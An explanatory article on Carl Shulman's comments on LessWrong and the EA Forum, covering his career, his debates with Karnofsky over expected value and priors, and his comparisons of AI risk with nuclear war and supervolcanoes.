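# Carl Shulman's forum comments on AI risk: expected value, comparing risks, and the case against a unilateral pause

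## Who is Carl Shulman, and what do his forum comments consist of?

Carl Shulman (born around 1982) is a Canadian-American researcher who has worked since the late 2000s on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and how they compare with other threats to humanity. He has written academic papers on the subject, several with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and has advised one of the field's largest funders. But much of his reasoning appears in comments under other people's posts on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. He usually replies to one particular claim, often including a number, and other users often respond.

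### Career

Shulman earned a philosophy degree at Harvard and then attended law school at New York University, according to EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Carl Shulman*. He worked at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital before joining the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to LessWrong Wiki's *Carl Shulman*. In late 2008 he contributed guest posts to an online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. By 2010 he was a visiting fellow at the institute, according to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. He later became a research fellow there.

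In early 2012 he was also Director of Careers Research at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists six posts he wrote there between November 2011 and February 2012. By September 2013 he was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), which staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote up. The encyclopedia entry still lists him as "currently" there, which is out of date because the institute closed in 2024. *Nick Bostrom—CV* gives 2005 to 2024 as Bostrom's years as its director.

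Shulman also became an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In 2018 it made a grant for a $5 million fund that he could direct at his discretion, according to a later version of EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*. When someone on the forum asked about his giving, Shulman said he was focusing on research and advising rather than finding grants.

Shulman's next known job was again in finance. Leopold Aschenbrenner hired him as director of research at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund Aschenbrenner built on his forecast of rapid AI progress (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*). The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and returned in August with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). The job gave Shulman a financial interest in the pace of AI, which is relevant to his recent comments against a pause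 by one country alone. However, he objected to the 2023 pause letter before the fund existed.

### The forums and the record

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. It grew out of a community of readers around Overcoming Bias, a blog begun in 2006, according to *Rationalist community*. Its members write about reasoning, decision-making and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. (Shulman also wrote on an older site for utilitarians, which EA Forum's *Felicifia* describes as an early home of several ideas that the movement later took up.)

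The two sites work in much the same way. Readers comment below a post and reply to each other's comments, so one post can carry several separate arguments. Readers also vote comments up or down. A comment's karma is the total of its votes, and a member's karma is the total for what they have written. Votes from members with high karma count for more. Karma is a weak guide to a comment's substance. In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, two long and careful objections from Matthew Barnett, one of Shulman's most persistent critics on AI competition, have 2 and 4 karma.

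Shulman's EA Forum profile had 387 comments and 5,707 karma in January 2026. An earlier copy of the profile, with 359 comments, opens with a remark about a pandemic bill that the Biden administration had put to Congress, so he has written only about 28 more since then.

He has written far fewer top-level posts. Rice lists seven on LessWrong, from March 2009 to June 2013, and six on the EA Forum, from November 2013 to September 2019. The subjects include voting as a form of charity, Newcomb's problem (a puzzle in decision theory) and lotteries in which donors pool their money and a random winner decides where it goes. None of the thirteen titles mentions AI. He did publish on AI elsewhere, mostly in papers. In a 2010 paper, he and Anders Sandberg considered human-level AI highly probable before 2060, according to the LessWrong Wiki's summary. He also keeps a blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*,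 and apparently "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts". His side of a live disagreement about AI risk is usually in the comments.

People sometimes attribute words to Shulman that he did not write. In 2021 Mark Xu wrote several LessWrong posts based on interviews with him, including "Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property". Open Philanthropy paid for the posts, which present largely Shulman's ideas in Xu's words. GiveWell's 2013 notes likewise give his main points in its staff's words. Transcripts are closer to the source, and they include a long written discussion with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress and the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. Where these differ from a comment Shulman wrote himself, the comment should normally get more weight, at least on what he thought at the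 time.

The main threads, with some years inferred from events the commenters mention:

- Early 2009, Overcoming Bias, later moved to LessWrong: a story by Yudkowsky about aliens who eat their young.
- About 2010, LessWrong: *Other Existential Risks*, on whether AI deserves priority over other dangers.
- About 2010, LessWrong: *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, on whether the Singularity Institute was harming its own cause.
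- Early 2010s: a dispute with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, over expected value.
- 2023 or soon after, EA Forum: what the open letters on AI risk changed.
- About 2024, EA Forum: Vasco Grilo on nuclear war and extinction.
- About 2024, EA Forum: Zachary Brown on AI and farm animals.
- About 2025, EA Forum: Nate Sharpe and Holly Elmore on pausing AI.
- About 2025, EA Forum: Matthew Barnett on whether competition makes AI developers take too much risk.
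- 2025, EA Forum: William MacAskill on how good the future could be.

### Terms, with one example

Suppose a disease outbreak would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next ten years. *Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Here that is 10 million deaths times 0.001, plus zero deaths times 0.999, or 10,000 expected deaths.

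A government *cost-benefit analysis* compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. Suppose a vaccine programme would prevent 5,000 expected deaths by halving the chance of an outbreak. A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent one expected death should be willing to spend up to $50 billion on the programme.

The 1 in 1,000 is a *prior*, the probability one assigns before seeing the evidence. If a laboratory then finds a warning sign that is ten times as likely to appear when an outbreak is coming as when none is, the odds move from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1 in 100, and the programme becomes worth almost $500 billion. Much of any argument like this is therefore about the prior and the strength of the evidence.

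The sum so far does not depend on people who are not yet born. When the risk is an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, their interests can outweigh everyone else's. How far they do depends on how one values future generations, as GiveWell's notes point out, and on how long civilization would otherwise last. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which the notes discuss, assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year. At that constant risk, civilization would last 1,000 years on average, and its chance of reaching a million years would be 0.999 to the millionth power, roughly 1 in 10<sup>434</sup>.

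Shulman told GiveWell that he expects Earth-derived civilization to exist in a million years, so he must think the yearly risk will fall greatly. The notes give several reasons why it might. Many of the risks come with new technologies, and there will be fewer surprises as technology nears its limits. Violence has declined over history. Settlements far apart in space would be hard to destroy together, and better surveillance or lie detection could stop rogue actors. The point about technology seems the most important because it would also apply to AI, with the danger concentrated in a transition that humanity either gets through or does not. Someone who instead expects new dangers to keep appearing at a steady rate should put a much lower value on preventing any one of them.

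Shulman also makes a case for reducing catastrophic risk that does not depend on special concern for the distant future. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he argued that the chance of a disaster killing billions of people alive today is high enough, and the cost of reducing it low enough, to justify the work.

### How he argues

Shulman puts numbers on claims, even odd ones. In a comment on a 2009 story by Yudkowsky, he asked whether natural selection would preserve the way of life of its aliens, who keep their young in a common pen and eat most of them. He imagined a tribe whose members put 90% of their effort into breeding and 10% into food for the pen, and who end up with 5,000 offspring, of which 30 escape being eaten. Any parent who gave less food and bred more would have more young among the survivors, so selection would push the feeding towards zero. The numbers are invented,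 but they make it easy to see which assumption a critic should attack. About sixteen years later, he made a similar argument about AI companies, in which each company gains by taking a little extra risk that everyone shares.

He also tends to test people's conclusions by applying their own methods to them. MacAskill had considered the possibility that the value of the future is a product of many factors, so that getting a few of them wrong ruins nearly everything. On that view, the future will probably fall far short of its best, which seems to leave enormous room for improvement. Shulman replied that the same assumption still applies after the improvement. If there are ten factors, each at a tenth of its best level, the future has 10<sup>-10</sup> of its possible value. Fixing one factor raises this to 10<sup>-9</sup>, a tenfold gain that still leaves almost all the value lost. He concluded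 that the worlds most worth working on are those where things would mostly go well unless some catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship, prevented it.

MacAskill replied, in Shulman's comment feed, that this depends on the number of factors. He said Shulman is right if there are a hundred, but perhaps not if there are five, because society might already have four of them right, and fixing the last would then take the future from a tenth of its potential to all of it. This reply is fair, and it limits Shulman's objection to the extreme version of the view.

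He has been equally critical of evidence that favoured his own side. In *Other Existential Risks*, a writer who doubts that superhuman AI will arrive early cites Shulman's remark that a survey used to support one short timeline suffered from selection bias. GiveWell's notes from 2013 include the same worry, that people who think existential risks are large are more likely to publish estimates of them.

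Shulman also checks claims against history. His examples for Wiblin and Harris included the American programme to track asteroids, which worked, and the Soviet bioweapons programme. Sometimes he uses a precedent mainly to show where it stops applying. He wrote that public fear did hold back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but that a country could carry on much as before without them. He argued that a country without AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) would be outgrown by whoever had it. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on his forecast of how AGI would affect an economy, which neither precedent can test.

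### Reading the comments

Many of the comments make little sense without the posts they reply to, and those posts may have changed. Brown, for example, originally opened his post by predicting that most of the potential harm from AI is to nonhuman animals. Shulman objected that AIs will probably far outnumber animals and could have more of most features one might use to measure harm. Brown conceded that he had been too quick and rewrote the opening, so the sentence Shulman objected to is no longer in the post.

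Even participants in the debate have misread Shulman. Sharpe's post on pausing AI cited his objections, but Shulman replied that it had left out the most important one. Elmore, who campaigns for an international pause, wrote that Shulman's position made much more sense once she understood that he was talking about a pause by one country alone.

Some of the comments are hasty. One reply to Grilo on nuclear risk begins "Rapid fire" and makes five points in clipped phrases and abbreviations, such as "VOI" for value of information (the worth of learning something before acting). But it also includes two views that are hard to find in his formal work. Shulman says he has favoured giving nuclear work unrelated to AI less than 1% of what he would give to AI at the margin, because the near-term risks from AI are larger and likelier, and work on them is more tractable and more neglected. He also says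 his views on "lock-in", the permanent entrenchment of one regime or set of values, go beyond what a paper on the subject "limited itself to". He very likely meant a 2022 paper on AGI and lock-in that he co-wrote. He doesn't argue for his view of lock-in in that reply, so the reply is much better evidence that he holds the view than that it is correct.

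## How should expected value be reckoned when the stakes are enormous?

Existential risk makes expected-value calculations awkward, because a tiny probability multiplied by trillions of future lives is still a huge number. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011), Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such calculations at face value. He had met many people who thought that any imaginable chance of preventing extinction made a charity the best one to fund. Shulman accepted Karnofsky's method but rejected the probabilities Karnofsky used.

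### Karnofsky's adjustment

Suppose a new restaurant has three 5-star reviews, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. Karnofsky noted that the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66. With this formula, three 5-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. The site average works as a prior, and a few reviews move the score only slightly away from it.

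For charities, Karnofsky used a bell curve as the prior. He set the average charity at 0 and measured the others in standard deviations, so about 16% of charities would score above 1. He also treated the error in an estimate of a charity's effect as a bell curve. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out how to combine the two by averaging the prior's mean and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard deviation. An estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 is adjusted to 5, while the same estimate with a standard deviation of 10 is adjusted to only about 0.1.

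Karnofsky then supposed that a rough estimate has an error as large as itself, so that an estimate of X could easily turn out to be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X<sup>2</sup>+1). It peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and falls as X grows, so an estimate of 100 is adjusted to about 0.01. In a second post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he showed that independent evidence can raise the adjusted value of a high estimate. Ten equally rough estimates of 10 raise it from 0.1 to 0.9, and a hundred raise it to 5.

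Commenting on GiveWell's LessWrong copy of the first post, Yudkowsky objected to the case in which the estimate is 10 and the error is 1. Almost all of the prior lies below 4, and almost all the true values that could have produced the estimate lie above 6, so neither supports the answer of 5. If the assumed prior and error were both right, an estimate that high would come up about once in a trillion tries, so anyone who saw one should doubt those assumptions.

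### Shulman's objection to the bell curve

Shulman first made a related objection on GiveWell's own blog, in two comments he wrote under GiveWell's second post on 10 and 12 November 2011. People often quote it from later threads on LessWrong or the EA Forum.

Shulman pointed out that on a bell curve, only one charity in tens of thousands would be more than 4 standard deviations above the median, and only one in hundreds of billions more than 7. But vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving charity in rich ones. Smallpox vaccination and Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution, which greatly raised crop yields, also look like enormous successes. Someone who really held the prior would always think a hoax or a systematic error more likely than a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, so they could not believe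 in these successes even with hindsight. Shulman wrote that "the model is broken" when it gives something a chance below 10<sup>-100</sup> and that thing then happens repeatedly.

Suppose a study supports a claim of this size, and its result is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The table compares three priors to show how much the prior matters. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of a charity's effect follows a bell curve, so each additional standard deviation multiplies the effect by a constant, here ten. In the fat-tailed distribution, charities become a thousand times rarer for each hundredfold increase in effect. Every comparison is with a charity at the 90th percentile.

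| Prior | 100 times as good: before the study | After | 10 billion times as good: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | below 1 in 10<sup>3,500</sup> | below 1 in 10<sup>3,500</sup> | practically zero | practically zero |
| Log-normal | 1 in 1,900 | 99.8% | 1 in 10<sup>29</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Fat-tailed | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> |

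So the smallpox case refutes the bell curve but not a log-normal prior this wide. (With a narrower one, where each standard deviation is a little less than a doubling, the chance of the hundredfold charity would still be about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.) Only much larger claims, such as those about existential risk, can separate the log-normal prior from the fat-tailed one.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should use a bell curve as their actual prior for lives saved. He thought a log-normal prior "quite defensible" and said he had used the bell curve to simplify the illustration. The philosopher Toby Ord sided with Shulman. He thought that even the log-normal's upper tail was too thin, and pointed out that it gives no probability to charities doing harm.

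Karnofsky then proposed testing whether a prior's probability of an effect of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold for any prior that passes, though he said he had not proved it. The fat-tailed prior in the table passes, and his conclusion holds for it. After the study, the hundredfold claim adds about 99 to the expected value, counting the 90th-percentile charity as 1, while the ten-billionfold claim adds only about 1. Shulman's objection therefore refutes Karnofsky's example but not his general advice, at least for priors that pass the test. With a fatter tail, the largest claims would dominate every expected-value sum.

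### The Charity Doomsday Argument

Shulman's comment of 12 November turned from past successes to the future. For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers had tracked 90% of the asteroids as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs. He used this to derive an absurd result from Karnofsky's prior:

1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting advanced civilization, then some charitable work, such as tracking asteroids, is immensely cost-effective, because it protects so many future lives.
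2. According to the prior, it is practically certain that no charity is immensely cost-effective.
3. Therefore humanity is practically certain to die out early, stagnate or have a cramped future.

He called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and asked why intuitions about charity should let anyone predict doom from an armchair. Suppose people lived to see spacecraft settle the galaxy, and had blueprints, radio messages and travellers from other stars as evidence. Someone who held the prior would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that a conspiracy had faked the evidence. Shulman thought that he and Karnofsky would both accept the evidence, so neither of them actually held the prior.

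He said that the argument also applies to a log-normal prior, though with less force. Its force depends on how many people the future could hold. Suppose, as a 2013 LessWrong post roughly estimated, that asteroid tracking cost $100 million and removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, that is 100 lives per dollar, or 100,000 times as good as saving a life for $1,000. Under the log-normal prior in the table, this is 5 standard deviations beyond the $1,000 charity, which is unlikely, but good evidence could make it believable. If 10<sup>30</sup> people could live, it is 19 standard deviations beyond, and the prior probability of a charity being that good is below 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>, even if the $1,000 charity is only average.

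### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number of victims big enough to make paying look worthwhile. Karnofsky thought his adjustment dealt with this problem, since a bigger threat gets a lower adjusted value.

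In a comment under a LessWrong post raising funds for the Singularity Institute, Shulman corrected a supporter of the institute who had cited him to show that GiveWell, a hundred years ago, would have argued against funding smallpox eradication. Shulman had said that the example priors would rule out such successes, which Karnofsky himself would see as a flaw, but not that GiveWell would use those priors. But he did think Karnofsky's actual intuitions were too conservative, because they gave too little probability to large-scale space settlement and too much weight to a feeling of absurdity.

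Shulman's argument about the mugging starts from the Solomonoff prior, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. Each extra bit of program halves the probability. A hypothesis would need 1,000 more bits to cancel out a payoff 2<sup>1,000</sup> times as large. But physical laws that allow vast payoffs are not much more complicated than laws that allow only small ones. The probability therefore falls far more slowly than the payoff rises, and this prior fails Karnofsky's test. Shulman concluded that Karnofsky escaped the mugging only by being infinitely certain of a thin-tailed distribution, which amounted to "assuming the problem away, not addressing it".

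Karnofsky replied that he and Shulman disagreed substantially about the right prior, though he said he had not endorsed a particular one and was not sure whether Shulman had. He thought his analysis was still useful to the many people whose priors were closer to his own, and left open whether it refuted the mugging. This answer is reasonable but concedes a lot, because anyone deciding whether to pay the mugger must first settle how thin the prior's tail is, which the formula can't determine.

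Another solution Shulman mentioned is to limit how much extra lives can matter. Most people, he noted, don't care much more about saving a billion billion puppies than about saving a billion. In a 2013 LessWrong thread, a commenter, probably Shulman, gave the example of valuing X good lives at 1 − 1/X<sup>2</sup>. More lives are always better, but the value never reaches 1. A reader objected that this formula ranks ten good lives for certain (0.99) above a 90% chance of an astronomical number (0.9), which seems badly wrong. The commenter had already suggested adding other terms, such as one for the share of all possible good that people achieve, but the reader thought some of the problem would remain.

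The same commenter also split the mugger's threat into two claims, first that vast payoffs are physically possible, and second that giving the mugger five dollars is more likely to produce one than any other use of the money. Realistic evidence can't rule out the first claim, but it easily defeats the second.

### The same future on both sides

Shulman's approach centers on comparing an action with other uses of the money. In the comment under the fundraising post, he granted that the prospect of huge future populations multiplies the value of reducing existential risk, for anyone who counts all those lives equally. But it also multiplies the value of anything else that reduces the risk even slightly. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that vaccinating children in Africa makes humanity slightly more likely to survive. If so, vaccination might be a billion times less cost-effective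 than focused work on existential risk, but probably not 10<sup>20</sup> times less.

Suppose that a million dollars of focused work lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10<sup>8</sup>, while the same money spent on vaccines saves 1,000 children and lowers the chance by one in 10<sup>17</sup>. If the future could hold 10<sup>30</sup> people, focused work saves 10<sup>22</sup> expected lives. Counting only the children, focused work is 10<sup>19</sup> times as good as vaccines. But the vaccines also save 10<sup>13</sup> expected future lives, which brings the ratio down to a billion. The ratio is still a billion if the future could hold 10<sup>40</sup> people.

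The one in 10<sup>17</sup> is a guess, and vaccines could even raise the risk, for example if faster economic growth brought dangerous technologies sooner. Still, for a ratio of 10<sup>20</sup> the effect of the vaccines would have to be as small as one in 10<sup>28</sup>, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. A billion to one is of course still an overwhelming case for the focused work. (Shulman also makes a cost-benefit case for such work that needs no future generations.)

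By 2013 Karnofsky was using a similar idea in his reply to the LessWrong post that supplied the asteroid figures and defended existential-risk charities against his adjustment. He said that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He added that his prior was about how an action compares with the alternatives, not how many lives it saves. If one action has a 10<sup>-10</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one life, someone who ranks the first far ahead may have overrated its chances. They may also have missed the ways in which helping one person leads to further help, and perhaps to a small chance of an enormous effect.

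Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who took part in both discussions, pointed out that this weakens the Charity Doomsday Argument. If ordinary good deeds also shape the far future, a large future makes all charities more effective, and a prior about how charities compare with one another no longer implies doom. A comment on the later EA Forum post *On priors* likewise notes that Karnofsky rejected the argument because his prior was about relative standing. Shulman's rule of symmetry thus weakens his earlier argument, though some of it survives. Under the log-normal prior in the table, the chance that a charity is even a billion times as effective as an average one is only about 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>.

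Beckstead also questioned the use of past successes. The Green Revolution's triumph does not show that its expected value was outstanding beforehand, just as a soaring share price does not show that investors could have known the share was underpriced. This is a good objection to some of Shulman's examples, but it applies less to vaccination, where donors can measure much of the benefit in advance.

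Karnofsky denied that a very low prior makes a belief immovable. If someone picks a random number up to 10<sup>100</sup> and reports it, a listener who had given that number a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of being picked will now think it more likely than not. This is true, but it doesn't justify a thin-tailed prior. A liar would almost never name that exact number, whereas a charity with a badly inflated estimate would report the same kind of huge effect as an exceptional one.

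In response to the 2013 post, Shulman suggested allowing for charities that do harm. He proposed multiplying two uncertain quantities. The first represents whether the charity mostly helps or harms, and follows a bell curve that is centred on zero or has much of its weight below zero. The second represents the scale on which the charity operates, and is always positive with a fat tail. If the first averages exactly zero and the two are independent, the expected value is zero however large the scale. But if the charity is even slightly more likely to help than harm, the expected value can again be enormous. Evidence about whether a charity helps or harms is therefore especially valuable when the stakes are high. Such evidence matters particularly for AI, since a reader of the post worried that safety-minded efforts could themselves contribute to a disaster.

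Years later, Shulman applied the rule of symmetry to an EA Forum essay on how many lives existential-risk work saves. The essay's estimates ran from one life per $100, if humanity never leaves Earth, to 10<sup>36</sup> lives per dollar on moderate assumptions and 10<sup>72</sup> on optimistic ones. Shulman objected that such estimates trace the routes to very large numbers for one kind of work and ignore them for the alternatives. Bednets have such routes too, and he put the expected number of lives saved by giving one at infinity. For example, a future civilization might run a vast number of simulations of situations like ours. If the people in them decide as we do, then on some decision theories anyone who gives a bednet is in effect choosing for all of them. An increase in the number of minds per star from 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> would raise both sides equally. He concluded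 that arguments for an advantage of more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) are almost always wrong. (He typed "less than", which another reader took to be a slip.)

One reader pointed out that if there is any chance of a bednet killing infinitely many people, the expected number of lives saved is undefined. Shulman agreed that the expected lives saved and taken are both infinite. This is awkward for him because dividing one infinity by another gives no defined ratio. The rule can compare a future of 10<sup>30</sup> people with one of 10<sup>40</sup>, but it needs a further principle once infinite futures are possible.

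### Fragile futures and animal minds

In 2025, Shulman objected to MacAskill that moving a fragile future from 10<sup>-10</sup> to 10<sup>-9</sup> of its potential gains little. This objection also concerns what an intervention changes and what it leaves unchanged. Shulman listed improved reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth as things that might make a world sturdier, and so more worth working on.

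MacAskill replied to Shulman that a few factors are different from a hundred, and he also raised a problem with comparing moral theories. He accepted the argument for worlds that go well because future people converge on the best values. But a future might also look good because the true morality is easy to satisfy, for instance if there is a low ceiling on value. In that case, it is misleading to compare futures by the percentage of the best possible value they achieve. Suppose the best possible future on a demanding theory is worth a trillion times the best on an easy one. Then 10<sup>-9</sup> of the demanding theory's best is worth 1,000 times as much as all of the easy theory's. MacAskill said that treating the two maximums as equal looks natural only because of the notation.

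Shulman had raised a problem of the same kind about animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had estimated how much welfare various animals are capable of compared with humans. Shulman thought its figures hugely overstated the case for focusing on tiny animals, though he said that a corrected version of the case still had a lot going for it. One of his complaints was about averaging over theories. Suppose an elephant matters either half as much as a human or twice as much, with equal probability:

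- In human units, an elephant is worth 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 humans, so the elephant comes first.
- In elephant units, a human is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × ½ = 1.25 elephants, so the human comes first.

Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities answered in a forum post that the value of a human should be fixed and animals measured against it. A reader of *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* asked whether a sentient alien would accept this choice of unit. Michael St. Jules argued for it in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* on the grounds that people understand the value of welfare through their own experiences, so their uncertainty is about the animals. He acknowledged that human units tend to favour animals more than other approaches do. According to *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, Rethink Priorities says it considered the problem "at length",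 and the problem does not by itself defeat the case for helping animals.

St. Jules's reason is good if the theories agree on how much human welfare matters and differ only about elephants. It is weaker if they also disagree about what makes human welfare valuable, because the supposedly fixed unit then changes from one theory to the next. Shulman told Bob Fischer, who worked on the estimates, that his disagreement went beyond the choice of unit to questions such as how to count the welfare of a single AI mind that directs billions of bodies.

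## How does he compare AI with other risks, and on what evidence?

Shulman thinks AI is far more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than volcanoes or the direct effects of nuclear war. In his comments he usually gives an upper or lower bound on a risk instead of an exact probability. The table compares three of these bounds with the estimates in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Risk | Shulman's figure | Date and thread | Evidence he gives | Ord's figure |
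|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from a supervolcano this century | well under 1 in 10,000 | 2023, EA Forum, replying to a claim that this is "plausible" | Our ancestors survived tens of millions of years of eruptions, and civilization can withstand them better | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons alone | below 0.1% | About 2023, EA Forum, answering Vasco Grilo under a 2020 post | Current arsenals are very unlikely to be enough | about 1 in 1,000 |
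| Disastrous outcomes from AI development | above 10% | About 2025, EA Forum, dispute with Matthew Barnett | None in the comment | about 1 in 10 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe over a century, while Shulman's AI figure has no end date and may include disasters that most people survive. Shulman mentioned his figure in passing, to show that someone can think the danger is large without wanting a permanent ban on AI.

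The volcano figure has the best support. If the extinction risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of surviving ten million years would be only about 1 in 22,000, although this ignores that only survivors can make the calculation. Some volcano researchers object that the modern world is so closely connected that it may be more vulnerable than our ancestors were. Their objection is a good reason to worry about famine but a much weaker reason to expect extinction.

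### Surveys and forecasters

AI has no comparable track record, so Shulman relies partly on expert opinion. When arguing about which causes are neglected, he cited a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from AI, and 48% of respondents gave 10%. He thought this amounted to hundreds of millions of deaths "or equivalent" this century (5% of 8 billion people is 400 million).

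He compared this with climate change, for which he used a central estimate of 83 million excess deaths by 2100. The user Arepo replied that a pessimistic estimate would be about 10 million deaths a year. Shulman answered that he was comparing averages, not worst cases. Averages are the right comparison for expected value, but using them makes the result depend heavily on the 5% figure.

The 5% is a median. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 14%. The share who gave them at least a 50% chance grew from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. When the same organisation surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the median was still 5% and the average was 9%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. These later results support the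 survey Shulman used. However, only about one in six of the researchers contacted in 2022 responded, and Shulman had criticised an earlier AI survey for selection bias.

Forecasters disagree much more. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 0.4%. Shulman acknowledged that forecasts on some platforms were much lower than the researchers' estimates. But he said forecasters with excellent records and more knowledge of AI tended to give higher estimates, and he expected more information to push forecasts up.

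There is some evidence against this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussion. Better information about AI may still improve forecasts of its progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but the question was about AI's abilities rather than the risk of catastrophe.

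### Nuclear war and its indirect effects

Shulman's low figure for nuclear war assumes that arsenals stay roughly as they are. His *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), a reply to a post by Jeffrey Ladish, described how the danger could grow. The United States was spending over $700 billion a year on its military, about a thirtieth of its output. At the share it spent in the 1950s and 1960s, about a tenth, it would have been spending over $2 trillion. If half of that went to nuclear weapons, and an intercontinental missile cost $50 million with everything included, the country could build more than 20,000 missiles a year. With several warheads on each missile, the United States and China could have millions of warheads within about a decade.

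Arsenals on that scale might cause extinction if combined with bioweapons and with drones that hunted survivors in bunkers. Ladish doubted some of the details, since weapons often become more expensive over time, but he edited his post to say it was about present risks.

Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024) put the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10<sup>-12</sup>, or about 1 in 170 billion, far below Shulman's limit. Grilo concluded that donors who want to prevent extinction should focus on AI, and Shulman agreed with that conclusion. Shulman said he would judge measures to reduce famine in neutral developing countries after a nuclear war mainly by the present lives they save, as GiveWell judges health charities. He also thought Ord's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction was too high.

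But he argued that Grilo had left out most of the existential risk, because a nuclear war could do its greatest long-term harm indirectly, even without a severe nuclear winter. If a war with Russia destroyed the NATO economies and their semiconductor supply chains shortly before someone built AGI, China would dominate the world, and one dictator's values might become permanent. All-out war would also make it much more likely that a state would release a secret stock of bioweapons while defences against them were in ruins. Even without either disaster, the war could destroy international cooperation and some of the good features of liberal democracy that might not arise again.

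Grilo made several objections:

- It would be a suspicious coincidence if the best ways to reduce the direct harm of nuclear war were also the best ways to reduce the indirect harm. Anyone worried about permanent dictatorship should work on that directly. Of the $15.3 million that grantmakers aligned with effective altruism had influenced for nuclear risk, most seemed aimed at near-term damage.
- Shulman's co-written paper mostly argued that lock-in was feasible, not that it was likely. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to an AI lock-in this century were below 10<sup>-8</sup>.
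- The United States might attack China too, rather than let it become the dominant power.
- Most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism probably involves no earlier catastrophe.
- Even extinction might not be final if AI did not cause it. Another intelligent species would probably evolve before Earth became uninhabitable, and Grilo put the chance that none would at about 0.05%.

Grilo also asked what evidence supported the claim about bioweapons.

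Shulman replied that near-term extinction makes up a much larger share of the total existential risk from AI than from nuclear war. Counting only direct extinction therefore understates the danger of nuclear war more than that of AI. On the first objection, he said that any nuclear measure good enough to be among the best for future generations would also save a tremendous number of people alive today, and that saving them should justify most of the spending.

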